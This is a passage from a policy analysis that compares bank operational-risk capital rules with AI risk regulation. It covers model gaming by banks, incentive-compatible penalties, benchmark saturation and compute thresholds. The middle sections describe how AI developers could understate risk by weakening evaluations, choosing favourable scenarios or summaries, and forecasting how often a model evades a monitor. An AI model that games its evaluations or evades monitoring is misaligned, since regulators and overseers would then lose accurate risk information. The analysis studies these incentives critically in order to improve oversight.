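Banks on the AMA held less capital relative to their income than banks on simpler methods, even though they had more frequent large losses. The table gives the medians from the 2008 data exercise. "Capital per large loss" is operational risk capital divided by the number of losses of €100,000 or more per year.

| Region | Capital as a share of gross income: AMA | Other banks | Capital per large loss: AMA | Other banks |
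|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 7.8% | 13.9% | €21.1 million | €30.8 million |
| Europe | 10.7% | 12.1% | €12.5 million | €19.7 million |
| Japan | 12.4% | 14.6% | €87.0 million | €213.7 million |
| North America | 11.6% | 13.1% | €15.4 million | €21.1 million |
| All regions | 10.8% | 12.8% | €16.9 million | €28.9 million |

One would expect this pattern if banks had used their models to reduce their required capital. Deductions for insurance and expected losses explain little of it, because most AMA banks claimed neither.

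The Committee gave several reasons for caution. AMA banks were generally larger and more complex, and they had been collecting loss data more thoroughly. A bank that records more of its losses will seem to have less capital per loss even if its risk is the same. The result also depends partly on income, which is a poor measure of operational risk. Relative to total assets, AMA banks in North America had more capital than other banks in the region. However, correcting for another of the Committee's caveats would probably widen the gap. The Committee divided capital by a single year's income, while the simpler methods use a three-year average, so capital at banks on those methods looks low when income is rising.

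Self-selection could also produce a gap without dishonesty. Where the AMA was optional, a bank that expected a high figure from its model could stay with a simpler method. The banks that adopted the AMA would then tend to be those with low figures, even if every model were accurate. This explanation is weaker in North America, where the largest US banks had to use the AMA.

Researchers have better evidence on credit risk, where several banks often lend to the same borrower through a syndicate. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared the estimates of banks within the same syndicates and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk. These banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in loan prices, which suggests that they contained less information. An earlier version of the paper found that estimates of a portfolio's probability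 of default could differ by as much as one percentage point, enough to improve the capital ratio on a typical loan portfolio by up to a third.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation*, found that German banks systematically underreported credit risk, especially when they had more to gain from doing so. In an earlier version of the paper, later default rates exceeded the banks' estimates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

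These studies make it more plausible that banks gamed the AMA, since many of the same banks had the same incentive. Their operational risk estimates were also much harder to check, because no two banks share an operational risk the way they share a borrower. But internal models did not always produce low figures. In ORX's 2015 data, the median US bank had more than twice the operational risk capital that the basic method would have required.

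Banks may also have responded to the rules by reducing their losses. Conlon, Huan and Ongena's working paper *Operational Risk Capital* studied the new capital requirement by using the difference between full adoption in Europe and partial adoption in the United States. Operational losses fell at the banks covered by the requirement, and the size of the fall depended on how they calculated capital. The rules may therefore have improved risk management even if the capital figures were wrong.

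### Making an accurate forecast the cheapest one

The AMA did not automatically penalize a bank whose losses exceeded its estimate. The market risk rules did, by raising the multiplier on a bank's capital requirement when too many daily losses exceeded its estimate. Sands, Liao and Ma concluded in *Rethinking Operational Risk Capital Requirements* that neither Basel II nor the Committee's proposed reforms created suitable incentives for operational risk.

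Migueis (2017), in *Forward-looking and Incentive-compatible Operational Risk Capital Framework*, proposed a capital rule that would reward honest estimates. Each bank would estimate the 95th percentile of its losses for the coming year, which it should exceed about once in 20 years, and hold twice that amount. If its losses turned out higher, it would have to hold extra capital afterwards. With an estimate of r and an actual loss of x, the total requirement is

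2r + 40 × max(x − r, 0)

Suppose the bank raises its estimate by $1 million. It needs $2 million more capital now, but $40 million less later if its losses exceed the estimate. At the true 95th percentile, the chance of that is 5%, so the expected saving is also $2 million. The bank therefore expects to need the least capital when it reports the true percentile, since a lower estimate adds more in expected penalties than it saves now, and a higher one adds more capital now than it saves in expected penalties.

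In Migueis's example, a bank has average losses of $800 million a year and a 95th percentile of about $2.5 billion. It normally holds about $5 billion in capital, but after one year in a hundred its requirement exceeds $103 billion, which no such bank could raise. Migueis therefore tested a version that limits the penalty in any one year and carries the rest forward. This lowers the extreme requirement to $26 billion, and the bank still needs the least capital on average when it reports honestly. It needs an average of $8.3 billion if it reports the true 95th percentile, $9.0 billion if it reports the 90th, and $9.2 billion if it reports the 98th.

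The calculation assumes that a dollar of capital next year costs the bank as much as a dollar today. Migueis accepts that banks would probably prefer to delay the cost and would still underestimate, unless the rule also charged them for the delay. The extra capital also comes too late to cover the loss that triggered it. A bank close to failure would have little reason to fear the penalty, because it might fail before paying it.

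### How much could an AI developer choose?

Touzet and colleagues sketch a framework for AI that divides the work between developers and regulators much as the AMA divided it between banks and supervisors. Their review of finance mentions the loss distribution approach as a way to measure operational risk, but not its removal from the Basel standards. They leave open who should build the models, who should audit them and whether the results should be public.

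A developer that followed SaferAI's method would first choose a few scenarios from hundreds of possible ones. It could omit the attack that its AI system would help most, perhaps because that attack had been rare. It would then choose a baseline, and starting with five ransomware groups instead of SaferAI's ten would halve the estimate of added harm. Five is well within SaferAI's plausible range.

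Test results also depend on how hard the developer tries. According to Ziosi and colleagues, evaluators may give an AI model fewer attempts, less computing time or weaker tools than later users will have, and small changes to the prompt can alter the score. A model that solves a task in 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Both figures are accurate, but the first makes the model look much less dangerous.

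The developer may also choose the experts who convert the scores into probabilities. SaferAI's human and simulated panels sometimes differed more than tenfold in their estimates of the increase in total harm, even though both used the same scenario, baseline and benchmarks. Two separate teams would each choose those inputs too, so their estimates could differ even more.

Even with all the inputs fixed, a developer could choose how to summarise the results. Suppose the limit were $200 million of ransomware damage a year. The AI of October 2025 would pass if judged by the most likely total in SaferAI's simulation ($103 million), but fail if judged by the product of the most likely values (about $260 million). It would also pass if the limit applied only to added harm, which is about $160 million when calculated from the most likely values.

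Today's developers also set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Ziosi and colleagues report that some stop development or withhold a model when it reaches a threshold, while others use a series of thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. Developers often leave out the safety margin that the EU's Code of Practice calls for. The Code accepts risk estimates in different forms, including a label such as "moderate", a grid of likelihood and impact, and a range of probabilities and costs. A regulator could not easily tell whether a risk that one company labels "moderate" is greater than one that another company estimates as a 2% chance of a €500 million loss.

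### Is a release limit a stronger temptation than a capital charge?

A bank gained a little from every reduction in its estimate. If the bank in the example lowered its estimate by 20%, it would need €93 million less capital. If capital cost eight percentage points a year more than borrowing, the bank would save about €7 million a year.

When a limit decides whether a developer may release an AI model, the temptation to understate risk is much stronger than under a capital charge, but only if the estimate is close enough to the limit for plausible changes to bring it under. Suppose a release is worth $1 billion to the developer. If an honest estimate of the risk is a tenth of the limit, the developer gains nothing by reporting less. If it is 20% above the limit, a small change in the assumptions that brings it under is worth the full $1 billion.

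With present methods, a wide range of estimates may count as "close enough". If a developer lowers each of the six factors that a model multiplies together by 20%, the result falls by almost three-quarters. No single change would look suspicious if experts already disagreed about each factor by more than 20%.

A developer can also underestimate risk without intending to mislead anyone. Suppose its staff build five reasonable models with independent errors, each typically too high or too low by a factor of three. If they persuade themselves that the lowest estimate is the most realistic, it will typically be about three and a half times too low.

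A regulator could add a safety margin to allow for this, but that might increase the temptation to underestimate risk. Colliard (2013), in *Rational blinders*, studied a similar problem in a theoretical model where banks know more about their risk models than the regulator does. Tightening capital requirements to allow for model error reduced lending, which encouraged more banks to adopt optimistic models. For AI, a larger margin would put more releases over the limit and give more developers a reason to seek a lower estimate.

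Developers don't always yield to commercial pressure. Ziosi and colleagues include restricting access and delaying deployment among the decisions that companies base on their test results, and both can cost a company revenue. However, a company that delays one release after an alarming test may still choose favourable assumptions when the evidence is ambiguous. Delays show that companies sometimes act on test results, but they are weak evidence that a company's estimate of the probability of catastrophe is accurate, and few companies publish such an estimate.

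The regulator could also make the limit less abrupt by requiring stronger safeguards as the estimate rises. A small error would then change the safeguards required for a release rather than determine whether the release could happen. The developer would still benefit from a lower estimate, as banks did, but would gain less from getting it under any particular value.

### Taking some of the choices away

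A regulator could prescribe the scenarios, the baseline and the way to summarise the results. This would make companies' estimates more comparable and prevent a developer from omitting an inconvenient attack. But if the regulator overlooked a danger, every estimate would be wrong in the same way. Developers might also concentrate their safeguards on the prescribed scenarios, so the regulator would need to change them regularly and keep some of them secret.

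An independent body could estimate many of the inputs. A bank knew more than its supervisor about its own controls, but an AI developer has no special knowledge of how many criminal groups exist or what a ransomware attack costs. One public team could estimate these quantities once and use the estimates for every company. The developer would still know more about its own AI system and safeguards, so outside checks would matter most for those inputs.

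Those checks are often less independent than they sound. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Proposed remedies include pooled or public funding, a regulator's list of auditors with rotating assignments, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Auditors also need access to more than a model's outputs, because testing those alone can miss risks. Deeper access could expose trade secrets or make the model easier to steal, and only a few organisations have the skills and computers to use it.

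Auditors also can't verify every kind of claim. According to Touzet and colleagues, SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight, certifies vessels on evidence from observations, measurements or tests, and not on probabilistic risk estimates, because nobody can verify them. It also keeps design, control of materials, and fabrication and testing independently checkable. Present AI systems can't offer the same guarantees, but a regulator could still require this kind of evidence where it can be obtained. An auditor can repeat a benchmark or attack a safeguard, but can only judge whether an expert's probability seems reasonable.

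Publishing the assumptions would help outsiders make that judgement. If a developer released its full calculation, a critic could replace 10 criminal groups with 40 and check whether the conclusion still held. Investors couldn't do this with the AMA figures, because a capital ratio did not show how much of it came from the choice of curve. Some details would help attackers, so the developer might have to show those only to the regulator. Publication also works better if the developer commits to its method before seeing the results, so that it can't try several summaries and release the most favourable one.

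Penalties for poor forecasts would be hard to apply to catastrophes. Migueis's rule, before its safety factor of two, adds $20 of capital for every dollar of loss above the 95th percentile. At the 99.9th percentile it would have to add $1,000, because the penalty applies so rarely. For an AI disaster with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, the equivalent penalty would be $10,000 for every dollar of loss. No company could pay that, and the company responsible might not survive the disaster.

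A regulator could instead penalise errors in forecasts that it can check soon, such as how much an AI model will help novices in a trial or how often it will evade a monitor. Migueis suggests that regulators could restrict a bank's growth or pay instead of requiring extra capital, and an AI regulator might set a stricter limit for a developer with a poor forecasting record. A developer could still forecast the checkable quantities honestly and choose favourable values for those that the regulator cannot check soon.

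Ames and colleagues proposed loosening the link between a bank's model and its capital requirement, so that scenarios and control indicators would also count. If an AI regulator treated the developer's estimate as one piece of evidence among several, the developer would gain less by lowering it. But the regulator would have more discretion, and developers would find it harder to predict which releases it would allow.

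## Do past observations describe next year's risk?

Past losses are a fairly good guide to a bank's ordinary losses in the near future, probably because its controls and culture change slowly. They were a poor guide to the legal costs that followed the 2008 financial crisis, which banks recorded years after the conduct that caused them. Estimates of AI risk may go out of date even faster, because models, safeguards, attackers and defenders can all change between releases.

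### One distribution for every year

The loss distribution approach assumes that past and future losses come from the same distributions. For the bank in the earlier example, this means the average of ten losses a year and the Pareto index of 1.5 stay the same throughout the record and afterwards. The version in *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020) also treats losses in different years as independent.

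Suppose instead that the bank had five losses a year in the first half of a ten-year record and 15 a year in the second. It would still estimate ten a year and hold €464 million of capital, although it would need about €608 million at the current rate. A modeller who compared the two halves would easily notice the change.

A change in the tail is much harder to detect. If the index fell from 1.5 to 1.3, the correct capital figure would rise to about €1.2 billion, but the bank would need about 170 losses after the change before the difference reached twice the standard error of its new estimate. At ten losses a year, that would take 17 years, and the risk might well have changed again by then.

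### Old conduct and new losses

Misconduct cost 26 large global banks more than $350 billion, about 15% of their equity, in the decade or so after the crisis (Busetto, Gardó and Klaus, 2019, *Implications of bank misconduct costs for bank equity returns and valuations*). The largest part was charges related to sub-prime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit. In 2014, Bank of America agreed to pay $16.65 billion and Citigroup $7 billion over mortgage-backed securities (The Conversation, *Banks pay a heavy price for the crisis*).

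These cases dominated the loss records of US banks. In *The information value of past losses in operational risk*, Curti and Migueis count more than $230 billion of operational losses at 38 large US banks between 2000 and 2017. Losses involving clients, products and business practices made up 78% of the total.

They were also among the slowest to reach the accounts. Aldasoro and colleagues measured the delays for more than 700,000 losses that banks had reported to the ORX consortium. The table gives the average delay in days for several types of loss.

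| Type of loss | From event to discovery | From discovery to the accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| External fraud | 117 | 81 | 199 |
| Internal fraud | 299 | 149 | 448 |
| Employment practices | 165 | 448 | 613 |
| Clients, products and business practices | 566 | 261 | 827 |
| All losses | 251 | 184 | 435 |

The delay averaged 827 days, so the business-practice losses that a bank recorded at the end of 2007 would have come from conduct in about September 2005. The largest lawsuits took much longer, as the 2014 settlements show. Across the ORX banks, losses relative to income peaked in 2009 when dated by discovery, but in 2011 when dated by entry in the accounts.

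Aldasoro and colleagues also found that credit booms were followed by larger operational losses. A bank's record can therefore show few losses while its staff are making sales that will later lead to lawsuits. A model fitted to that record would give a capital figure too low for the losses that follow.

After the settlements, the models could instead overstate risk. Ames and colleagues complained that modelled capital went "always up", because a new record loss tended to raise it even when the bank had already fixed the weakness behind the loss. For example, many banks had cut back their sub-prime lending by the time its legal costs entered their models.

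### Should a bank be able to delete an old loss?

Some American politicians wanted capital requirements to depend mainly on a bank's current business. The House of Representatives passed two bills that would have required a forward-looking assessment of operational risk that did not rely solely on past losses. *Is Operational Risk Regulation Forward-looking and Sensitive to Current Risks?* (Migueis, 2018) examined whether the existing rules met that standard.

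He answered that the AMA could have met it in principle, but that US regulators had pushed banks to rely on their own loss records. In 2011 they advised that scenarios should not lower an estimate based on loss data, and that adjustments for control indicators should be small. In 2014 they promised extra scrutiny of any bank that used other firms' losses to lower its estimate. This guidance made a bank's own past losses a rough minimum for its estimate.

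Regulators treated the number of losses and their sizes differently when a bank left a business. A bank that sold its credit card division could generally stop counting card fraud when it estimated frequency. It faced a higher standard for removing a large legal loss from its severity data, partly because a bank often remains liable for past conduct after selling the business.

Migueis thought a statistical reason was more fundamental. Banks usually respond to a huge loss by closing the business or fixing the fault, so the same failure is unlikely to cause the next huge loss. If they can then delete the loss from their data as irrelevant, their models will permanently underestimate the risk, because losses from new businesses take time to appear.

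Suppose a bank loses €1 billion once every ten years, each time in a different business. It closes that business and, a year later, deletes the loss from its data. The bank loses an average of €100 million a year, but for nine years in ten its data contain no such loss. Deleting the losses wrongly assumes that no other business will fail in the same way, though each deletion looks reasonable on its own because the bank has left that business.

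Keeping every loss in the data will overstate a bank's risk for years if the bank has permanently given up risky activities. Exits are also hard to define, and Migueis asks whether a bank that stops sub-prime lending but still sells mortgages has left the business.

A shorter record lags less behind a changing risk, but chance affects its average more. If the number of losses grows by 20% a year, a ten-year average will be 58% below next year's expected number, and a two-year average 24% below. But chance alone would typically move an average based on 20 losses by about 22%, compared with 10% for one based on 100. The two-year record also drops a large loss after two years, whether or not the bank has fixed what caused it.

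Expert scenarios might have covered lawsuits that had not yet appeared in banks' accounts. But the experts had an incentive to keep capital low, and Migueis notes that banks also feared a high estimate of legal exposure could create further liability if it became public. For the same reason, an AI developer might hesitate to record a high estimate of the harm its model could cause.

### What past losses could predict

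Federal Reserve economists Curti and Migueis (2016) tested whether past losses were useful despite these problems. *Predicting Operational Loss Exposure Using Past Losses* used data from 31 US banks to predict the 95th percentile of a bank's losses in the following year. For each additional loss above $100,000 that a bank had averaged per year, that percentile was about $4.6 million higher, even after controlling for the bank's size, its debt, supervisors' ratings and recessions.

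They also tested a simplified loss distribution model, which drew simulated losses directly from each bank's record. Its 95th percentile predicted future losses when used alone, but added no reliable information once they controlled for the other factors. When they also controlled for lasting differences between banks, a higher percentile went with lower future losses. They attributed this to chance, because a bank that has just had a very rare loss is unlikely to have another within a short sample. These results are direct evidence against the model's main use, though a fitted tail might have done somewhat better than the raw record.

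In their later study of 38 banks, Curti and Migueis predicted losses one quarter ahead. A 1% higher average number of losses over the previous year was associated with 0.85% higher total losses in the next quarter, and a 1% higher average loss size with 0.39% higher total losses. Total losses remained informative for up to three years. They think the loss record reflects things that are hard to measure directly, such as the quality of a bank's controls and its appetite for risk.

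Their main tests dated each loss by when the event occurred, which gives the forecast an unrealistic advantage because a bank often doesn't know about an event until much later. But the results changed little when they used accounting dates instead, so the evidence that past losses help predict the near future is fairly strong. For the reasons given earlier, that evidence does not extend to the one-in-a-thousand-year loss.

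### When a benchmark score changes its meaning

SaferAI's risk models account for more capable AI because they use what Murray and colleagues call "static, forward-looking mappings" from benchmark scores to harm. This improves on a bank's loss record, which could change only after a loss. But each mapping still reflects what the experts assumed about attackers and defenders when they made it.

With its most likely values, the ransomware model gives harm of about $590 million a year for AI that solves both benchmarks. With the same benchmark scores, harm would fall to about $370 million if better defences lowered the chance of success at each of the nine steps by 5%, or rise to about $1.2 billion if the number of criminal groups doubled.

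Two models with the same score can also pose different risks if their safeguards differ. The experts assume that criminals have full access to the AI system, which may overstate the danger from a model that reliably refuses their requests. That assumption becomes much more realistic if a developer later publishes a model with the same score for anyone to download, because criminals may be able to remove its safeguards.

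The baseline without AI also gets older. As more criminals use AI, new attack records include its effects, so nobody can collect new data that AI hasn't affected.

Rapid progress can also make a benchmark too easy. Once an AI system solves every task in it, the curve gives the same estimate for that system and any stronger one, so the method needs new benchmarks whenever progress is fast.

Benchmarks often lose their usefulness in this way. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language-model benchmarks between one month and nine and a half years old. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are near the highest level observed and too close to tell apart reliably. Nearly half of the benchmarks were saturated, and older ones were more likely to be. Keeping the test questions private made little difference, but benchmarks compiled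 by experts lasted longer.

Most of these benchmarks test general abilities, so the study doesn't show how quickly tests of dangerous skills will saturate. It also measures saturation by comparing leading models with one another, and several models can be stuck at the same score without having mastered the task. A score close to 100% is a more serious problem for a risk estimate, because the experts were never asked about anything harder.

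### Updating and leading indicators

The simplest remedy is to update the estimate whenever a developer tests a new model. Looking up a new score on an existing curve takes almost no time, but redrawing the curve is much slower. Murray and colleagues report that a single risk model can require up to a month of part-time work from each expert. Developers will therefore be tempted to update only the score.

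British banks' estimates of misconduct costs were inaccurate even though the banks updated them frequently. The banks set aside additional money for mis-selling payment protection insurance and other products in every year's results from 2014 to 2019, according to New City Agenda's *The top 10 retail banking scandals*. If each revision had been equally likely to go up or down, the probability of six increases in a row would have been 1 in 64. Accounting rules explain part of the pattern, because a bank makes such a provision only once a payment is probable. A regulator could still apply the same check to AI risk estimates. A long run of revisions in one direction would suggest that the developer was reacting too slowly.

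A new model also gives its developer a reason to dismiss an alarming test result, since the result came from the previous version. AI developers have an advantage over banks here because they can repeat the old test on the new model, whereas a bank cannot rerun 2006 with its new controls. A regulator could apply the old result to the new model until the developer has repeated the test.

Leading indicators are measurements that change before the harm does. Banks had control indicators, but Migueis found that for most risks no standard models had emerged to link them to losses. Supervisors' ratings of risk management predicted almost nothing in the 2016 study. In the later study, past losses were better predictors than the number of problems Federal Reserve examiners had found. Credit booms were more useful as a warning, but for the whole industry rather than for a particular bank.

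Benchmark scores have the same weakness, so Murray and colleagues suggest also watching attacks directly. They predict, for example, that ransomware attacks per criminal group will rise once AI solves BountyBench, and they expect the rise to be large enough for security firms to notice. Tracking these attacks would give earlier warning than counting the final damage.

### Expiry dates

An estimate could also expire after a fixed period. Suppose the limit on harm is $1 billion a year, the current estimate is $250 million, and harm doubles every eight months. If the estimate is right, harm will reach the limit after two doublings, or 16 months. If present harm is twice the estimate, it will reach the limit in eight months. The expiry date should therefore depend on how close the estimate is to the limit, how uncertain it is, and how fast harm is changing.

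An estimate should expire sooner after some events, such as when its benchmark saturates or someone releases an equally capable model without safeguards. Akhtar and colleagues recommend criteria for retiring or revising benchmarks, and a risk estimate could expire along with the benchmark it depends on. Expiry needs a consequence. For example, the developer could be required to restrict access until it has a new estimate. A rule like this would help little if people had already downloaded the model.

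Banking's closest equivalent to an expiry date was a fixed period after which old losses dropped out of the data. Migueis warned that very short periods would make capital jump after a large loss and fall sharply in other years. They would also reward a bank for waiting until its losses dropped out. An expiry date for the whole estimate creates a better incentive, because the developer must produce new evidence to keep its permission.

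### Comparing predictions with harm each year

Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage from a common harm such as ransomware. If yearly records showed no change, that would be strong evidence against the model, but a prediction that harm will rise "significantly" is hard to disprove.

Even if a prediction matched the outcome, the match would not show how much of the change AI had caused. To make that easier to judge, Murray and colleagues recommend recording what the best closed models and the best openly available models can do at each date, because criminals can use the two kinds in different ways.

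Delays in recording harm would also distort the comparison. If harm doubled every year and took 435 days to enter the records, as the average operational loss did, the latest figures would show about 44% of the current level. A regulator might wrongly conclude that an accurate model had predicted more than twice the real harm.

Migueis's plan to tie bank capital to such comparisons remained a proposal. However, researchers have found ways to deal with losses that are recorded late. Aldasoro and colleagues had data up to early 2019 but ended their trend analysis in 2017 because the most recent quarters were incomplete. Others have used the delays in earlier cases to estimate how many recent losses are still missing. An AI regulator with several years of records could make similar estimates, provided new kinds of attack did not take longer to discover than old ones.

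## Did the standard formula work better?

Under the standard formula, a bank can no longer change its capital figure by choosing a different severity curve, and anyone with its accounts and loss records can check the arithmetic. But it is doubtful that the formula measures operational risk better than the AMA did, because it mostly measures the bank's size, and several jurisdictions have switched off the part that responds to a bank's own losses. AI regulators already use similar simple proxies, which have some of the same strengths and gaps.

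### How the formula works

The calculation starts with the business indicator, a measure of business volume that a bank works out from its accounts and averages over three years. It combines net interest and dividends, fees and other operating items, and the results of trading and other financial positions. A trading loss counts as much as a trading profit of the same size, so losses no longer lower the requirement, as they could under the old income-based methods.

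The bank then takes 12% of the first €1 billion of the indicator, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that. The sum is the business indicator component (BIC).

Past losses enter through the internal loss multiplier. The bank calculates a loss component (LC), which is 15 times its average yearly operational losses over the previous ten years, after recoveries. The multiplier and the capital requirement are then

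multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (LC / BIC)^0.8)

capital = BIC × multiplier

When LC and BIC are equal, the multiplier is ln(e), which equals 1, and past losses make no difference. Higher losses raise the multiplier above 1, and lower losses reduce it below 1.

A bank with a business indicator of €5 billion has a BIC of €720 million, which is 12% of the first €1 billion plus 15% of the remaining €4 billion. The table shows its capital at different levels of past losses.

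| Average yearly losses | Loss component | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 0.54 | €390 million |
| €24 million | €360 million | 0.83 | €597 million |
| €48 million | €720 million | 1.00 | €720 million |
| €96 million | €1.44 billion | 1.24 | €894 million |
| €480 million | €7.2 billion | 2.08 | €1.5 billion |

A single loss of €480 million would double the average from €48 million to €96 million. The bank would need €174 million more capital until the loss dropped out of the record ten years later. It might need slightly more for the first three years, because operational losses also count as expenses in the business indicator.

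The Basel Committee ignores past losses for banks with an indicator of €1 billion or less, unless a national supervisor decides otherwise. A larger bank whose loss records don't meet the Committee's standards must hold capital equal to at least the full BIC, so it can't lower its capital requirement by failing to record its losses.

### Two tests of the 2016 draft

The best-known tests of the formula used the draft of March 2016, which had five rates, from 11% to 29%. Its loss component was 7 times average yearly losses, but the multiple rose to 14 for losses above €10 million and to 19 for those above €100 million.

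Peters and colleagues simulated 1,000 years of losses for a small, a medium and a large bank whose risk never changed. Each bank had a constant business indicator of €2 billion and about 1,000 losses a year, about ten of which came from a heavy-tailed distribution. Even so, a bank's capital requirement could more than double from one year to the next, and two banks with identical risk could have requirements that differed by more than a factor of two.

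The test was less realistic for the large bank, which lost roughly €1 billion a year, about half its business indicator. The bank in the table loses about 1% of its indicator when the multiplier is 1. A twofold difference between identical banks is still smaller than the sixfold difference that chance could easily produce in the earlier AMA example.

In *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach*, Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016), who worked at Intesa Sanpaolo and Credit Suisse, criticized the draft for nearly the opposite fault. They found that capital changed too little when a bank's risk really did change. Doubling the loss component raised capital by at most 33%. If two banks were of similar size but one had only small losses and the other only huge ones, their capital requirements would differ by no more than 50%, compared with more than thirtyfold under an AMA-style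 model.

They also ran a simulation with 134 realistic combinations of loss frequency and size. For each, they generated ten years of losses 100 times, then calculated capital with the draft formula and with a simple loss distribution model fitted to the same losses. The formula's results varied more, mainly because banks of very different sizes can have similar losses. In a related test, the formula's capital covered yearly losses up to a percentile that ranged from about the 99th to beyond the 99.9999th.

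This comparison favors the internal model because the simulated losses followed a lognormal curve, as the model assumed. The test therefore left out the uncertainty over which curve to choose. Some of the variation in size among banks with similar losses may also reflect real risks that have not yet caused a loss.

The two criticisms are compatible. A run of bad luck can raise a bank's capital requirement even if its risk has not changed, while a dangerous new business has little effect on the requirement until it grows large or starts losing money.

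The Committee's final version reduced the first problem for many banks but made the second one worse. For a bank with an indicator of €5 billion and a multiplier of 1, a single loss of about €2.5 billion would have doubled capital under the draft. Under the final formula, doubling capital would take a loss of about €3.7 billion, ignoring the loss's effect on the indicator. Doubling the loss component now raises capital by at most about 26%, compared with 33% in the draft. Large losses also no longer get extra weight, so a bank that loses €48 million every year has the same loss component as one that loses €480 million once a decade, although the second is in much more danger from a single event.

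The bank from the earlier sections has ten losses a year above €1 million. With ten years of records, its AMA figure could have been anywhere from €167 million to €2.15 billion, depending on its estimate of the Pareto index. If its business indicator is €5 billion and its average recorded loss equals the expected loss for each index, the standard formula gives between €588 million and €770 million. This narrower range is a great improvement if the AMA's range comes from estimation error. But if two banks actually have indices of 1.8 and 1.2, the formula requires only about 31% more capital from the second, whose risk is about thirteen times as large.

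### Insurance against losses that are almost certain

Banks could also lower the figure without becoming safer. *Regulatory Arbitrage in the Use of Insurance in the New Standardized Approach* (Migueis, 2020) describes one way that would work under the final formula.

In his example, a bank's yearly losses average $1 billion, with a 99th percentile of $15 billion. Almost every year it loses at least $400 million. It buys a policy that pays the first $400 million of losses each year, for a premium close to $400 million. Because the formula deducts insurance payouts from losses, the average falls to $600 million and the loss component falls from $15 billion to $9 billion. The 99th percentile falls only to $14.6 billion. The bank has just paid for its ordinary losses in advance, but the formula doesn't count insurance premiums as losses, although it does count money set aside in reserves.

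Capital would fall by less than the loss component. If a bank with a multiplier of 1 insured 40% of its average losses in this way, its requirement would fall by 13.2%, or about €95 million for the bank in the table. Migueis estimates that each dollar taken off average losses would lower capital by about $4.40 and save the bank about 15 cents a year. Financing the premium would cost about 5 cents, plus the insurer's profit.

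He showed that the scheme could be profitable but gave no evidence that any bank had tried it. In the latest public figures he could find, from 2009, insurance recoveries were only 3% of operational losses. In data from ten large US firms, about 20% to 45% of average losses recurred almost every year, which suggests how much a bank could insure with simple one-year policies.

Each remedy has a drawback. Regulators could count premiums as losses, but that would discourage banks from buying real insurance against disasters. They could stop deducting insurance payouts, but that would also weaken the incentive to buy real insurance. They could cap the deduction, but that would only limit the scheme, not end it.

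### Which countries count past losses?

The Basel standard lets a country set the multiplier to 1 for all its banks. Capital then depends only on the business indicator, so insurance of this kind no longer lowers a bank's capital requirement. The European Union chose this option when it introduced the formula in January 2025, as Australia had done earlier. The United Kingdom will do the same when its version starts in January 2027.

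A bank's past losses then have almost no effect on its capital requirement. If the bank in the table had average losses of €96 million a year, it would need €894 million of capital in a country that used the multiplier and €720 million in one that did not. The national option makes banks within a country easier to compare, but it brings back some of the differences between countries that a common standard was supposed to remove.

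American regulators have also proposed leaving out past losses. The Federal Reserve says a bank's requirement would be "in line with its business volume", with reductions for activities where the Fed has observed lower operational risk. *Bulletin 2026-9* (2026), from the OCC, which regulates national banks, also describes a standard requirement based on business volume. Holland & Knight (2026) explains that a bank would multiply its business indicator component by 12.5 to get its operational risk-weighted assets, with no multiplier for past losses.

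According to Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026), income from investment management, investment services and non-lending treasury services would be discounted to 30% of its value. The firm puts total operational risk-weighted assets for the covered bank holding companies at about $927 billion, which corresponds to about $74 billion of capital at 8%.

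This would not necessarily leave the banks with more capital overall. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026), staff explain that changes to the annual stress tests would lower projected operational and trading losses, roughly offsetting the higher charges for operational and market risk. Together, the proposals would lower capital requirements for the largest banks by 4.8%.

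The charge would be compulsory only for the largest banks. Banks in the next two size categories, which generally have between $100 billion and $700 billion of assets, could avoid it, including the American operations of foreign banks (Clancy, 2026, *Foreign banks can swerve US Basel op risk capital charges*). Two banks of similar size on either side of the boundary could therefore face very different rules for the same risk.

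The head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the regulators proposing the formula, is sceptical that a complex standard formula can measure operational risk accurately (Hill, 2026, *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Risk-Based Capital Proposals*). He wanted comments on a simpler method. Since the formula depends on little except size, a simpler one might lose very little.

Others want regulators to collect more information instead. The Risk Accounting Standards Board's *Comment on Operational Risk Measurement, Supervisory Evidence, and Forward-Looking Risk Sensitivity* (2026) supports removing the internal models but points out that business volume doesn't measure the state of a bank's controls. In its example, a volume-based formula may treat two payment platforms with the same income alike, even though one runs on ageing systems with critical audit findings still open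 and the other is automated and recently tested.

The group proposes a pilot study in which banks would report standard facts, such as unresolved audit findings and the results of resilience tests, with no effect on capital. Regulators could then check whether these facts predict losses. The pilot might well fail, because Curti and Migueis found that supervisors' own ratings predicted very little. But they also found that past losses help predict future ones, so it is odd that the American formula would leave past losses out. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration*, the banks would at least have to keep collecting and reporting their losses.

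It is far too early to tell whether the standard formula requires banks to hold enough capital for rare disasters. It has applied in Europe for less than two years, and the American rule has not yet had its final vote, so for now the case for the formula rests on simplicity and comparability.

### Training compute as a measure of AI risk

An AI regulator that didn't trust developers' risk models could likewise base its rules on something easier to check, such as training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps on decimal numbers). California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶ and places extra duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The revenue test especially resembles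 the business indicator.

Compute has the main advantage of the Basel formula, because two people with the same records should reach nearly the same figure. For common language models, a standard approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly above the EU's line. The developer can calculate this before training begins.

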